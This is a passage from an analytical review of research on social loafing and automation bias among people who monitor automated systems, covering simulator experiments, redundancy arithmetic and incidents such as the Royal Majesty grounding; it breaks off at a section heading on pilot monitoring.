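People may also work harder because they expect a partner to do badly. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* says this effect, called social compensation, occurs when the task is meaningful to them. For example, an operator paired with a trainee might check every pump twice. But low expectations can also reduce effort. The same article describes a 1985 experiment by Jackson and Harkins in which people who expected little effort from their co-workers reduced their own to keep things fair.

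In 1983 Norbert Kerr ran an experiment, described by Shepperd, in which people pumped air towards a target, alone or with a partner. They tried less hard with a capable partner who worked hard, which is free riding. They also tried less hard with a capable partner who slacked, apparently because they didn't want to be taken advantage of. When the slacker sat beside them but worked separately, they pumped as hard as people on their own, so those with a slacking partner were not just copying what they saw.

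These results are compatible if people treat a partner who can't do the job differently from one who won't, and if they care enough about the outcome to accept some unfairness. A trainee can't yet do the job, and few operators would let a tank overflow to punish a lazy colleague. People are therefore more likely to compensate for a weak partner in a control room than in an experiment on pumping air. But this depends on their knowing that the partner is weak, and a colleague who has quietly stopped checking looks much the same as one who has checked and found nothing.

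### Can a machine be the partner?

Everything so far concerns human partners. An automated aid also shares the work and usually does its part well, so the collective effort model would predict less effort from the person working with it. But people may not feel that they share responsibility with a machine, and it can't judge them for slacking.

Skitka reports that, among the students who had an aid in the flight simulation, those who agreed more strongly that it let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors, where 1 would mean that agreement and errors rose exactly in step. These links are fairly strong, and they are what one would expect if students were loafing.

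Yet the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate had almost the same correlations, .44 and .59. That looks more like trust. With only 39 students, the data can't show which attitude mattered more: the true value behind a correlation of .44 could plausibly lie anywhere between about .14 and .66. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds, which also fits trust. (Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion from these figures, but the correlations are negative, so a higher estimate of the aid's mistakes went with fewer errors.)

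Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when they work with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The other half had to correct the mistakes of a robot arm called Panda, which had supposedly already marked the defects on each board. Panda made no mistakes on the first 240 boards but missed five defects on the last 80.

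Students working with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet they uncovered about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and said they had tried just as hard and felt just as responsible. The researchers suggest that the students kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw, like the students in the space-capsule experiment who opened the right readings but did not take them in.

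This result is interesting but not secure. The reported probability of such a difference arising by chance, .029, comes from a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot can only make things worse. A two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. The statistical comparisons of time and area used only the first three blocks of boards, before Panda had missed anything. The students had also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one of them about working with robots, so the groups may have differed from the start.

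Panda may also have harmed performance simply by leaving students so few defects to find, which would be a simpler explanation than loafing or trust. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, spread over the whole session, while those working with Panda had none in the first 240 boards and then five. Experiments on vigilance have long shown that people report fewer signals when signals are rare.

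In an earlier experiment, *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), people filled gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, once for their own collection box and once for a box they shared with either a person or a robot. Sharing with either partner did not affect how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made. However, they reported the least effort when sharing with the robot, even though they rated its performance as worse than a human partner's. This fits the collective effort model poorly, because a weak partner should have made their own work matter more. It would make sense if they felt that a robot was not judging them. But bag-filling keeps the hands busy and leaves a visible pile of results, so it is very different from watching for something that rarely happens.

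Research has not settled whether having an AI on a team leads its human members to loaf. In a series of experiments reported in *Idle Minds* (2025), the effect varied with how strongly people perceived the AI as present and how confident they were in their own knowledge. Loafing may therefore differ between machines, since an alarm panel has hardly any presence, while an adviser that talks through its reasoning could have a strong one. People quite readily treat computers as team partners. *Lean back or lean in?* cites an experiment in which a robot's presence affected performance on simple and complex tasks much as a person's did, which suggests that a machine can at least serve as an audience.

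### Telling loafing from trust

Operators may check less because they trust an aid to catch the fault, or because they loaf when the work is shared. These explanations are hard to separate because a reliable partner also gives people a reason to loaf. Both predict fewer checks as an aid gets better, so an experiment that varies only the aid's reliability can't show which one is responsible.

A more informative experiment would keep the aid the same and vary whether operators are individually accountable. Researchers could tell half of the operators that a supervisor would see their individual misses, and the other half that only a joint score for operator and aid would count. If operators skip checks purely because they believe the aid is accurate, both groups should check about equally often. If they are loafing, the first group should check more.

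That comparison isn't enough, because evaluation makes people watch more carefully even when they aren't sharing the work. The experiment would also need operators without an aid, scored in the same two ways. If operators loaf because they share the task with the aid, scoring them individually should narrow the gap between operators with and without it, not just raise everyone's performance. The task would also have to be harder than Skitka's, on which students without the aid had almost no room to improve.

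The circuit-board task could be adapted to test whether the rarity of unmarked defects explains the result. Another group of students could see the same red marks as Panda's partners, but be told that these were known defects and that their job was to find any others. They would inspect the same boards and wait just as long for an unmarked defect, but would have no partner sharing the search. If they also found only 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, the robot's role as a teammate would not explain the result.

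If a control centre tells its operators how often the aid really fails, those who overestimate it may check more. This may not work on operators who are loafing, because they may already know the failure rate and be relying on someone else to catch the failures.

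## What happens when two people monitor the same automation

In many control centres, an operator shares the watch with an automated aid and a colleague. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin put volunteers in a similar position in a series of experiments published from 2007 onward. They wanted to know whether people check an automated system less when a partner is also checking it, and whether two people who both check less still catch more errors than one person alone.

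### Three jobs at once

The volunteers ran a simulated chemical plant. In the version that Cymek and colleagues used in 2016, the volunteers did two jobs by hand. The first was to order a chemical. The screen showed how much the plant had and how much it needed, and the volunteer had ten seconds to work out the difference mentally and order that amount. The second was to drain used coolant from two vessels and refill them by opening and closing valves in a set order, which took at least 14 to 38 seconds each time.

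The third job was to supervise an automatic system that controlled the plant's reaction chambers. It displayed one chamber at a time, with a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it was about to take. The experimenters said the system was quite reliable but not perfect. To cross-check a diagnosis, volunteers clicked buttons that revealed raw readings such as temperature, pressure or valve settings. Each diagnosis depended on two readings, so a full cross-check took two clicks. Volunteers who found a contradiction had to switch the chamber to manual control.

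Checking took time away from the other jobs. If a volunteer did nothing, the chamber disappeared after five seconds and another appeared shortly afterwards. Each click on a reading added three seconds, while the clock on the arithmetic problem kept running.

Volunteers with a partner did the manual jobs alone and shared only the supervision of the automation. The experimenters introduced the partners to each other, and each had to wait for the other to type in a network address before practice could start. This was for show, and the two then worked separately. The instructions said only the pair's joint result would count. If one partner caught an error, the other would not hear about it, but both would get credit.

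### Fewer checks with a partner

Cymek and colleagues report that in a 2007 experiment by Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues, people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation cross-checked it significantly less than people working alone and were at greater risk of omission errors.

In a 2011 study, Marold varied what people believed about their partner. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, reports that people put in less effort with a partner than alone, even when the experimenters described the partner as motivated. When people heard that the partner might slack, they worked harder to make up for it. Kerr's volunteers, by contrast, reduced their effort when they pumped air with a capable partner who slacked.

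Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. The first group worked alone. The second believed that a crewmate was monitoring in parallel. The third believed the same, but also expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report back on it. People in the second group checked the automation significantly less than people in the other two groups. They were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure.

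Two people who each check less may still check more between them than one person does. Neither the 2007 nor the 2013 experiment compared the combined work of a pair with that of an individual, so they did not show that a second person is useless. People working alone in these experiments also checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have improved on them. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews in a flight simulator did no better than individuals, but they did not measure how often each person checked.

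### Do two people still check more than one?

In a 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues compared 18 people working alone with 18 working in nine pairs. Everyone saw 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes. The researchers credited a pair with a full cross-check if at least one partner had opened both necessary readings.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully cross-checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
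| A person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner made about 25% fewer full cross-checks than people working alone (p = .03). Over the session, people working alone checked slightly more, perhaps because they were getting quicker at the manual jobs, while people with a partner checked slightly less, so the gap widened. Time on watch therefore did not reduce checking by itself, at least within 48 minutes.

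The combined figure is harder to interpret. In an average pair, both partners checked about 44 of the diagnoses, only one checked 81, and neither checked 19. A person working alone left about 32 unchecked. So the pairs in this experiment left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked than individuals did, which would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real.

However, the difference between pairs and individuals was not statistically significant (p = .18). If pairs and individuals checked equally often, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 18% of such experiments. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable, but the result does not establish that, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of 30 or more checks.

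The analysis also seems to have counted each pair twice. Eighteen individuals and nine pairs give 27 separate results, which would leave 25 degrees of freedom (the number of results minus the number of groups). Cymek and colleagues report 34, which fits 36 results, so they apparently entered each pair's score once for each partner. Counting each pair once would give a p-value between about .18 and .34, depending on how much the pairs' scores varied. The study is therefore weaker evidence both for an advantage of pairs and for the lack of one.

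The pairs' advantage was clearest in about the first eight minutes. It then shrank as people working alone checked more, and almost vanished apart from one later four-minute block. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since nobody could make more than 12 full checks in a block and pairs averaged more than ten. But if partners also come to rely on each other over time, the first few minutes of a shared watch are a poor guide to the rest.

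### Loafing, or getting on with other work?

After the session, people with a partner were much less likely to agree that they had been solely responsible for the monitoring. Their median answer was 1.5 on a four-point scale, compared with 4 among people working alone. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were or how well they thought they had done. This fits the idea that people can loaf without noticing.

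Each volunteer with a partner may have cross-checked less because they were still the only person ordering chemicals and changing coolant. It can make sense to move time from a job that someone else is also doing to one that nobody else will do, and this looks the same as loafing in a log of cross-checks. Cymek and colleagues recorded how well people did the manual jobs but did not report the results, so we can't tell from their paper whether the time saved on checking went into other work.

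Operators double-check fewer diagnoses both when they skip checks to keep up with other jobs and when they simply put in less effort, but the remedies differ. An operator who is too busy may need fewer jobs, while one who is putting in less effort needs a reason to check.

### Missed failures and expected feedback

The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the experiment could not measure whether people missed failures. Two further experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured both cross-checking and failure detection. People who worked with a partner and did not expect individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Pairs did not outperform individuals even when Cymek combined the partners' results.

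A 25% drop in detections can mean a much larger percentage rise in the miss rate. For example, if people working alone found 80 of every 100 failures, people working with a partner would find 60, and the number each person missed would double from 20 to 40.

Another group with partners in Cymek's experiments expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did have an advantage over people working alone. Expecting feedback also reduced the effect of having a partner in the 2013 experiment.

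These results help to separate loafing from trust in the automation. Both partner groups supervised the same kind of system and had the same reasons to trust it. They differed mainly in whether they expected anyone to look at their individual results, and that was enough to change how much they checked, as the collective effort model predicts.

The experiments do not clearly show that feedback removes loafing specifically, because they did not include people who worked alone and expected the same feedback. The reason may not matter to a control centre, as long as checking improves. But the volunteers were promised feedback after a single session, and the effect might fade if operators learned over months that nobody did much with the figures.

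Being evaluated can also distort how people work. Bertović describes a 2009 study by Gaal and colleagues in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have finished far sooner. They said they were afraid of what their superiors would think, and worked more normally once the researchers assured them of anonymity. In a control room, an operator who checks every reading to look good in the log may neglect something else.

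### When the second person checks after the first

The experiments described so far used parallel redundancy. In sequential redundancy, the second person may be able to see what the first has done and so judge how much is left to find.

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied shared checking with a routine task. According to Bertović, students looked for 12 errors in transcripts, either alone or in a chain where another checker, such as a fellow student, a teaching staff member or a computer, worked before or after them. Students working alone made fewer errors than those in a chain. Students also made more errors when they thought the other checker was highly reliable, and loafed less when the researchers could identify their individual work.

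*Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Cymek and Manzey applied the idea to quality control. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often as time went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

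A nearly perfect first checker affects the second person in much the same way as a nearly perfect automated aid. It is hard to tell whether the second person is loafing or justifiably trusting the first, having watched them get nearly everything right. In either case, the arrangement fails when the first checker makes one of their few mistakes, which the second check is meant to catch.

One possible safeguard is a blinded check, in which the second person does not see the first person's results. Bertović describes this practice in the German nuclear industry, where the safety standard for parts of a reactor's primary circuit requires two independent manual ultrasonic tests. An inspector hired by the plant's owner and one working for the authority each test the parts without seeing the other's results, then compare them. Even so, the two often know each other, and both are likely to know what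 the previous inspection found. Practitioners in other industries told Bertović that a supervisor usually checks only the report. That may catch a wrong entry, but not a defect that the first inspector never recorded.

Blinding stops the second person from seeing that the first has done good work, but the second person still knows that someone else is doing the same job, which is another reason to check less. The partners in the 2016 experiment couldn't see each other's checks either, and they still checked less than people working alone.

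### Inspectors who did not loaf

Bertović tested sequential checking with people who had some training in non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. Most were trainees, and the others were instructors or researchers. They looked for possible flaws in ultrasonic images of parts of copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel, and measured them. No results could be traced to individuals, which should have made loafing easier.

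In one experiment, 29 people examined the same 20 images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the same task after them. They did equally well both times. The images contained 37 marks, and on average people missed one of them in each condition. They measured five marks wrongly when they thought they were alone and six when they expected a partner to follow.

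This is only weak evidence that people don't loaf when they expect someone to check after them. People missed only one mark on average, so detection had little room to improve when they thought they were working alone. Bertović also points out that people may have recognised the images the second time, or approached both sessions the same way regardless of the instructions.

The other experiment was about the person who checks second. Fifty-five participants had to verify a report, supposedly written by an earlier inspector, against the images. The report contained 13 errors: three missing marks, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Participants who read that the earlier inspector had long experience checked no less carefully than the others, contrary to what Bertović expected, and the two groups rated the inspector's work similarly. Only five participants thought the inspector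 had done better than they had.

The participants' final results had fewer missed marks and false alarms than the report, though just as many measuring errors. Bertović interprets this as social compensation. But anyone who corrects a few errors without adding new ones will improve on a faulty report. To show that the participants worked harder than usual, the experiment would have needed another group checking a report with hardly any errors.

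Cymek and Manzey's experiment came closer to providing that comparison, because the first checker was nearly perfect and the second person did check less. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of people, so comparing them can't prove that the first person's accuracy explains the contrast, but it is the most likely explanation. This is a concern for control centres because their automation and staff are usually good, which makes them more like the experiment in which the second person checked less.

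### How much would change in a real control room?

The experiments that found loafing in automation monitoring all come from Berlin and used closely related simulations. Their results are consistent, but a shared feature of the task could have influenced them all. An experiment by an independent group using a different simulation would be a stronger test.

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate loafing. In the 2016 experiment, 35 of the 36 volunteers were students with no experience of the task, and they had nothing to lose if the simulated reactor overheated. Bertović's participants rated their task as interesting and useful for their careers, and many took part alongside classmates or colleagues. People tend to loaf less when they value the task and work with people they know, as operators usually do. The instruction that partners would share all the credit also made loafing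 more attractive, because a second check of the same diagnosis earned the pair nothing. Telling people that their own results mattered too restored much of the checking.

Laboratory experiments may also hide loafing because participants know someone is watching them. The researchers who ran the circuit-board experiment with the robot Panda make this point in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, and they expect a much greater loss of motivation in longer shifts with routine work and little feedback. Cymek says that testing this prediction will require skilled workers in real workplaces.

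The pace of the work could affect the result in either direction. A new diagnosis appeared about every 20 seconds, so volunteers constantly had to choose between checking it and doing something else. An operator on a quiet night shift may have time to check everything without relying on a colleague. But if faults are very rare, the operator has less reason to expect another check to find anything.

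The Berlin volunteers could not talk to each other, whereas operators usually can. The average pair in 2016 checked 44 diagnoses twice and left 19 unchecked, so better coordination could in principle have closed most of the gaps without extra effort. Two operators could agree that one will check the even-numbered chambers first and the other the odd-numbered ones, then swap if there is time. Each would know which checks depended on them. But if they never swapped, only one operator would check each chamber and the redundancy would be lost.

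## How much a second operator adds: the arithmetic

A second operator helps by catching faults that the first one misses. If each operator misses a fraction p of faults, independently of the other, both miss a fraction p². For example, if each misses 10% of faults, the pair misses 1%.

This calculation assumes that operators check as carefully with a partner as alone, that they don't tend to miss the same faults, and that somebody acts as soon as either notices a problem. It also leaves out false alarms, which become more frequent with a second operator. If each operator raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet hours, and the centre acts on either one's report, it will respond to a false alarm in nearly 4% of those hours.

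### How much loafing cancels the benefit

Let p be an operator's miss rate alone and q the miss rate with a partner. If the two operators' misses are still independent, the pair misses q² of the faults, which is fewer than one person working alone as long as q is below the square root of p. For p = 0.1, the limit is about 0.32. Two operators who each miss 10 faults in 100 alone could each miss 31 in 100 when paired, and together they would still miss slightly fewer than one of them working alone.

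If an operator working alone finds 90 of 100 failures, loafing cancels the benefit of adding a second operator only when each person's misses more than triple. That takes a fairly modest drop in detections, from 90 to 68. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. A drop of that size would take each operator from 90% to 67.5%, and the two together would miss 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% that one person misses alone. If people find 80% alone, the pair would miss 16%, compared with 20% for one person. Loafing on this scale cancels the benefit only when people working alone find more than about 89% of failures.

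The 2016 Berlin experiment allows a rough check of this arithmetic if an omitted cross-check counts as a miss. People working alone omitted 22% of the 144 checks, and people with a partner omitted 41%. The two calculated figures below are the squares of these shares and are not in the paper by Cymek and colleagues.

| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully cross-checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person alone (observed) | 112 |
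| Two people who each check as much as they would alone (calculated) | 137 |
| Two people who each check as little as the partners did (calculated) | 119 |
| Pairs in the experiment (observed) | 125 |

A second person who checked as much as someone working alone would have added about 25 checked diagnoses. The real pairs gained about half that, though the gain was not statistically significant. They checked slightly more than the calculation predicted for two loafing people, which means their omissions overlapped less than expected. The partners couldn't see each other's checks or talk, so they can't have arranged this. With only nine pairs, the smaller overlap may be luck. For example, if several careful volunteers happened to sit beside careless ones, those pairs would have covered more than two average volunteers.

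### Could a pair do no more work than one person?

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, analysed a team whose members each decide how carefully to watch. Watching carefully takes effort, and if the whole team misses a fault, every member receives the same punishment. With n members who each have a miss rate of q, the team's miss rate is qⁿ. Each member weighs the expected punishment against their own effort. Adding a member makes a team miss less likely, so everyone then watches a little less carefully.

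Whether the larger team misses fewer faults depends on how quickly the effort of reducing misses rises as each operator becomes more careful. Cheng showed that the team improves only if, when an operator cuts their own miss rate by 1%, the marginal effort needed to cut it further rises by more than 1%.

A simple example falls exactly on this borderline. Suppose each look at the displays takes the same effort and catches half of the faults that nobody has noticed yet. An operator working alone takes three looks, which leaves one fault in eight, and decides that a fourth isn't worth the effort. If a partner takes two looks, the operator takes only one more and stops at the same point, so the pair misses as many faults as one person would. If the two also split the blame, each facing half the punishment, even the third look would not be worthwhile, and the pair would miss one fault in four.

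The Berlin volunteers did not cut back this far. Two partners together made an average of 169 full cross-checks, about 50% more than one person working alone, although both of them checked some of the same diagnoses. Cheng's team members care only about punishment and effort, and know how much everyone else is doing. The volunteers presumably also wanted to follow their instructions, and they could not know how much their partners were checking.

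### Larger crews

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons: an added component can fail in a way that disables all the others, people may shirk because they expect others to do the work, and people may take more risks once they believe a system is safer.

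Sagan illustrated the first reason with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also disable the other engines. Suppose each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. An aircraft would then lose all power on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two, and 11.5% with three. A control centre runs a similar risk if its second operator can send commands as well as watch, because that operator could send a wrong one.

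Sagan's model of shirking assumes that one guard alone is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard would be more plausible, which makes each reduction smaller than the last. Bunn also tried a milder factor of 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one crew member succeeds under each assumption.

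| Crew size | Subtract 15 points per added person | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second person helps in all three versions, so the disagreement is about adding a third person or more. Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was. The shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues suggests it levels off, since people put in 82% of their solo effort with one partner and 74% with five. If effort at monitoring fell in the same way, six people who each caught 75% of faults alone would together catch about 99%. However, the Berlin volunteers lost 19 percentage points with just one partner, more than Sagan assumed.

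The table fits control rooms better than it fits guards in one respect, because one operator who notices a stuck gauge is enough, while one effective guard may not be. Bunn pointed out that a force able to defeat three attackers might have no chance against ten, and that guards who feel outnumbered may run away, so adding guards could make each one more effective.

Cymek and colleagues cite Clarke's *Human redundancy in complex, hazardous systems* (2005) for the point that adding people doesn't improve safety as straightforwardly as adding technical components. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force using Sagan's three reasons. Shirking made the extra guards inefficient, but security fell only when guards could also be infiltrators. That result depends on how the simulation represented infiltration, and infiltration has no close equivalent in most control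 rooms. The result still agrees with the arithmetic so far, in which loafing usually wastes much of a second person's effort without making the pair worse than one person.

### When both operators miss the same faults

Some faults are harder to notice than others, and two operators will tend to miss the hard ones together. The correlation between their misses, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The pair's miss rate is then:

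q² + r × q(1 − q)

The first term is the rate at which two independent operators would both miss a fault, and the second is the increase due to their tendency to miss the same faults. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which here is the joint miss rate minus q², divided by q(1 − q), the variance of one operator's misses.

If each operator misses 20% of faults (q = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), the pair misses 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%, of the faults. At this correlation, when one operator misses a fault, the other also misses it 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their misses were independent. One operator who misses only 10% when working alone would do better than the pair. The table shows other combinations of q and r, for comparison with that 10%.

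| Each operator's miss rate with a partner | Pair's miss rate, r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no loafing) | 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 30% | 9% | 14.3% | 19.5% |

If neither operator loafs, correlation can't make the pair worse than one person, because even a correlation of 1 only brings the pair back to 10%. But moderate loafing and moderate correlation together can make the pair worse.

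A shared automated aid creates such a correlation even if the operators never influence each other. Suppose there are 300 faults, and the aid reports 200 of them. Both operators respond to all 200. Each operator independently misses 60 of the remaining 100, so both miss the same 36. Over all 300 faults, each operator misses 20% and the pair misses 12%, exactly as in the example with r = 0.5. The correlation comes entirely from the aid, which leaves both operators to find the same 100 faults without its help. A manager who knew only that each operator missed 20%, and assumed independence, would expect the pair to miss 12 faults instead of 36.

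An operator who missed 10% of all the faults alone would have missed 30 of the 100 unreported ones, fewer than the pair missed. The square-root rule still works if it is applied only to the unreported faults. For a solo miss rate of 0.3, the limit is about 0.55, so misses need to rise by only a little over 80% to cancel the second operator's benefit. A real aid would report far more than two-thirds of faults, but this does not affect whether one operator or two would miss more, as long as the operators respond to everything it reports.

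In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. If two such students missed events independently, they would both miss the same event about 17% of the time. A single student without an aid missed only 3% of these events, although students with the aid did better overall.

If common-cause failures like the one at Buncefield defeat every check on 5% of faults, adding operators cannot bring the miss rate below 5%. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that had three hydraulic lines for safety, all running through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

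Norman also suspects that shirking helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 reviewers had failed to notice switches that were apparently upside down. Shirking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of noticing the mistake, all of them would miss it less than 1% of the time. More likely, few of them examined the switches, or many relied on the same wrong information.

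People can also take more risks because they trust a backup that will fail from the same cause as the main part. Farnam Street reproduces Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joint had two rubber seals. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that the cold would stop the first seal from sealing properly. Four managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold also affected.

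### Three watch officers and one position source

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the error lasted so long.

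About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the ship's compass and speed without allowing for wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed "DR" on a small screen behind the main console. The autopilot did not detect the change.

Three officers took turns standing four-hour watches, and the ship grounded during the ninth. If each watch had had an independent 50% chance of catching the problem, all nine would have missed it only about once in 500 such failures. But their checks were far from independent. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the failure, both positions came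 from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed.

The master also asked the officers whether they had seen the buoys along the route. The chief officer had found a radar target where he expected the first buoy, and reported that the ship had passed that buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, well to the west, but glare on the water had kept him from checking by eye. The second officer had not seen the next buoy but said he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. The master took these answers as separate confirmation of the ship's position, but both officers had relied on the GPS.

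The officers had independent evidence of the ship's position. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the correct lane would not normally see, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing, so they did not prevent the grounding. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated its position from land-based radio signals and gave the right location after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers twice that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking them.

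The officers stood their watches one at a time, so the accident is not good evidence of social loafing, but it does show how little several people can add when they rely on the same source. A fourth officer plotting the same GPS coordinates would probably have missed the error too. One careful comparison with the Loran-C that evening should have exposed it.

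## What flight-deck and air traffic evidence shows

Most experiments on automation and shared monitoring tested students. Airline pilots train for years, take regular tests and travel in the aircraft they monitor. They also normally work in pairs. If experience, high stakes or a colleague could prevent automation bias, it should be rare on the flight deck.

### Professional pilots and engine fires

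Some aircraft display emergency checklists on a screen that tracks skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested how this affects decisions during a simulated engine fire. In the study, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist. The evidence against the shutdown must therefore have been possible to see. Simulator studies with professional crews are usually small, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 50 percentage points.

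In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and others reported a further experiment with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. These pilots flew the simulator alone. They missed up to 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. After a false engine-fire alert, every pilot shut the engine down, and 67% later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

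The unanimous shutdown is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because a pilot might reasonably act on a fire warning alone. A fire is urgent, an airliner can fly with one engine off, and false fire warnings are rare. But a pilot who had knowingly relied on the warning alone should have remembered doing so. The false memories suggest that many of the pilots believed they had confirmed the fire.

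The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only after the experiment, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots check more and feel more accountable. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, expecting individual feedback restored students' checking. Pilots may respond less because employers and regulators already examine them regularly.

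### A direct test of two-person crews

Skitka compared individuals with pairs, using the same flight simulation as in the comparison of students with and without an aid. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons, and the other acted as co-pilot. Both were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, but the co-pilot also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

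Across the whole experiment, crews of one or two people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither average differed significantly between individuals and pairs.

Skitka does not give separate averages for individuals and pairs, but the standard deviation for missed events was 1.81, so with 48 crews of each size, a difference of about 0.7 events would have been statistically significant. If co-pilots had monitored fully independently and as well as the pilots, the overall average of 1.85 would mean about 2.6 missed events for individuals and 1.1 for pairs. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. A smaller gap, such as 2.1 against 1.6, could easily have gone undetected, although it would still mean that pairs missed about a quarter fewer events. The second student may therefore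 have reduced missed events, but by much less than a fully independent monitor would have.

In the same experiment, learning about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed, but not the number of events they missed. Even after that training, crews followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Another group learned only that they must check the aid's instructions, rather than that they could. These crews followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among crews with ordinary training.

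Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. This prompt had no effect on either kind of error. It could hardly have helped with events the aid did not announce, because it appeared only with the aid's instructions.

The task made it hard for a second person to help. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a co-pilot had only that long to look up from the arithmetic, notice the problem and tell the pilot. A pilot could also follow a wrong instruction before the co-pilot could object. Skitka did not record who looked at what. The co-pilots may have noticed very little, or noticed and said nothing, or the pilots may have watched less because they had a partner. Only the last of these would be social loafing by the pilot.

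*Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based hiring, cites the published version of this experiment (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) as evidence that team decisions are not a suitable way to reduce automation bias. That conclusion is too general, because the experiment tested pairs of students in which only one could act while the other did arithmetic.

NASA ran a companion study with professional pilots, which Mosier and others published in 2001. Automation bias persisted in two-person crews, and neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had an effect. The benefit of training among students may therefore not extend to professionals. The study shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate automation bias, but because every crew had two pilots, it can't show how many errors a pilot would have made alone in the same conditions.

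### One pilot flies and the other monitors

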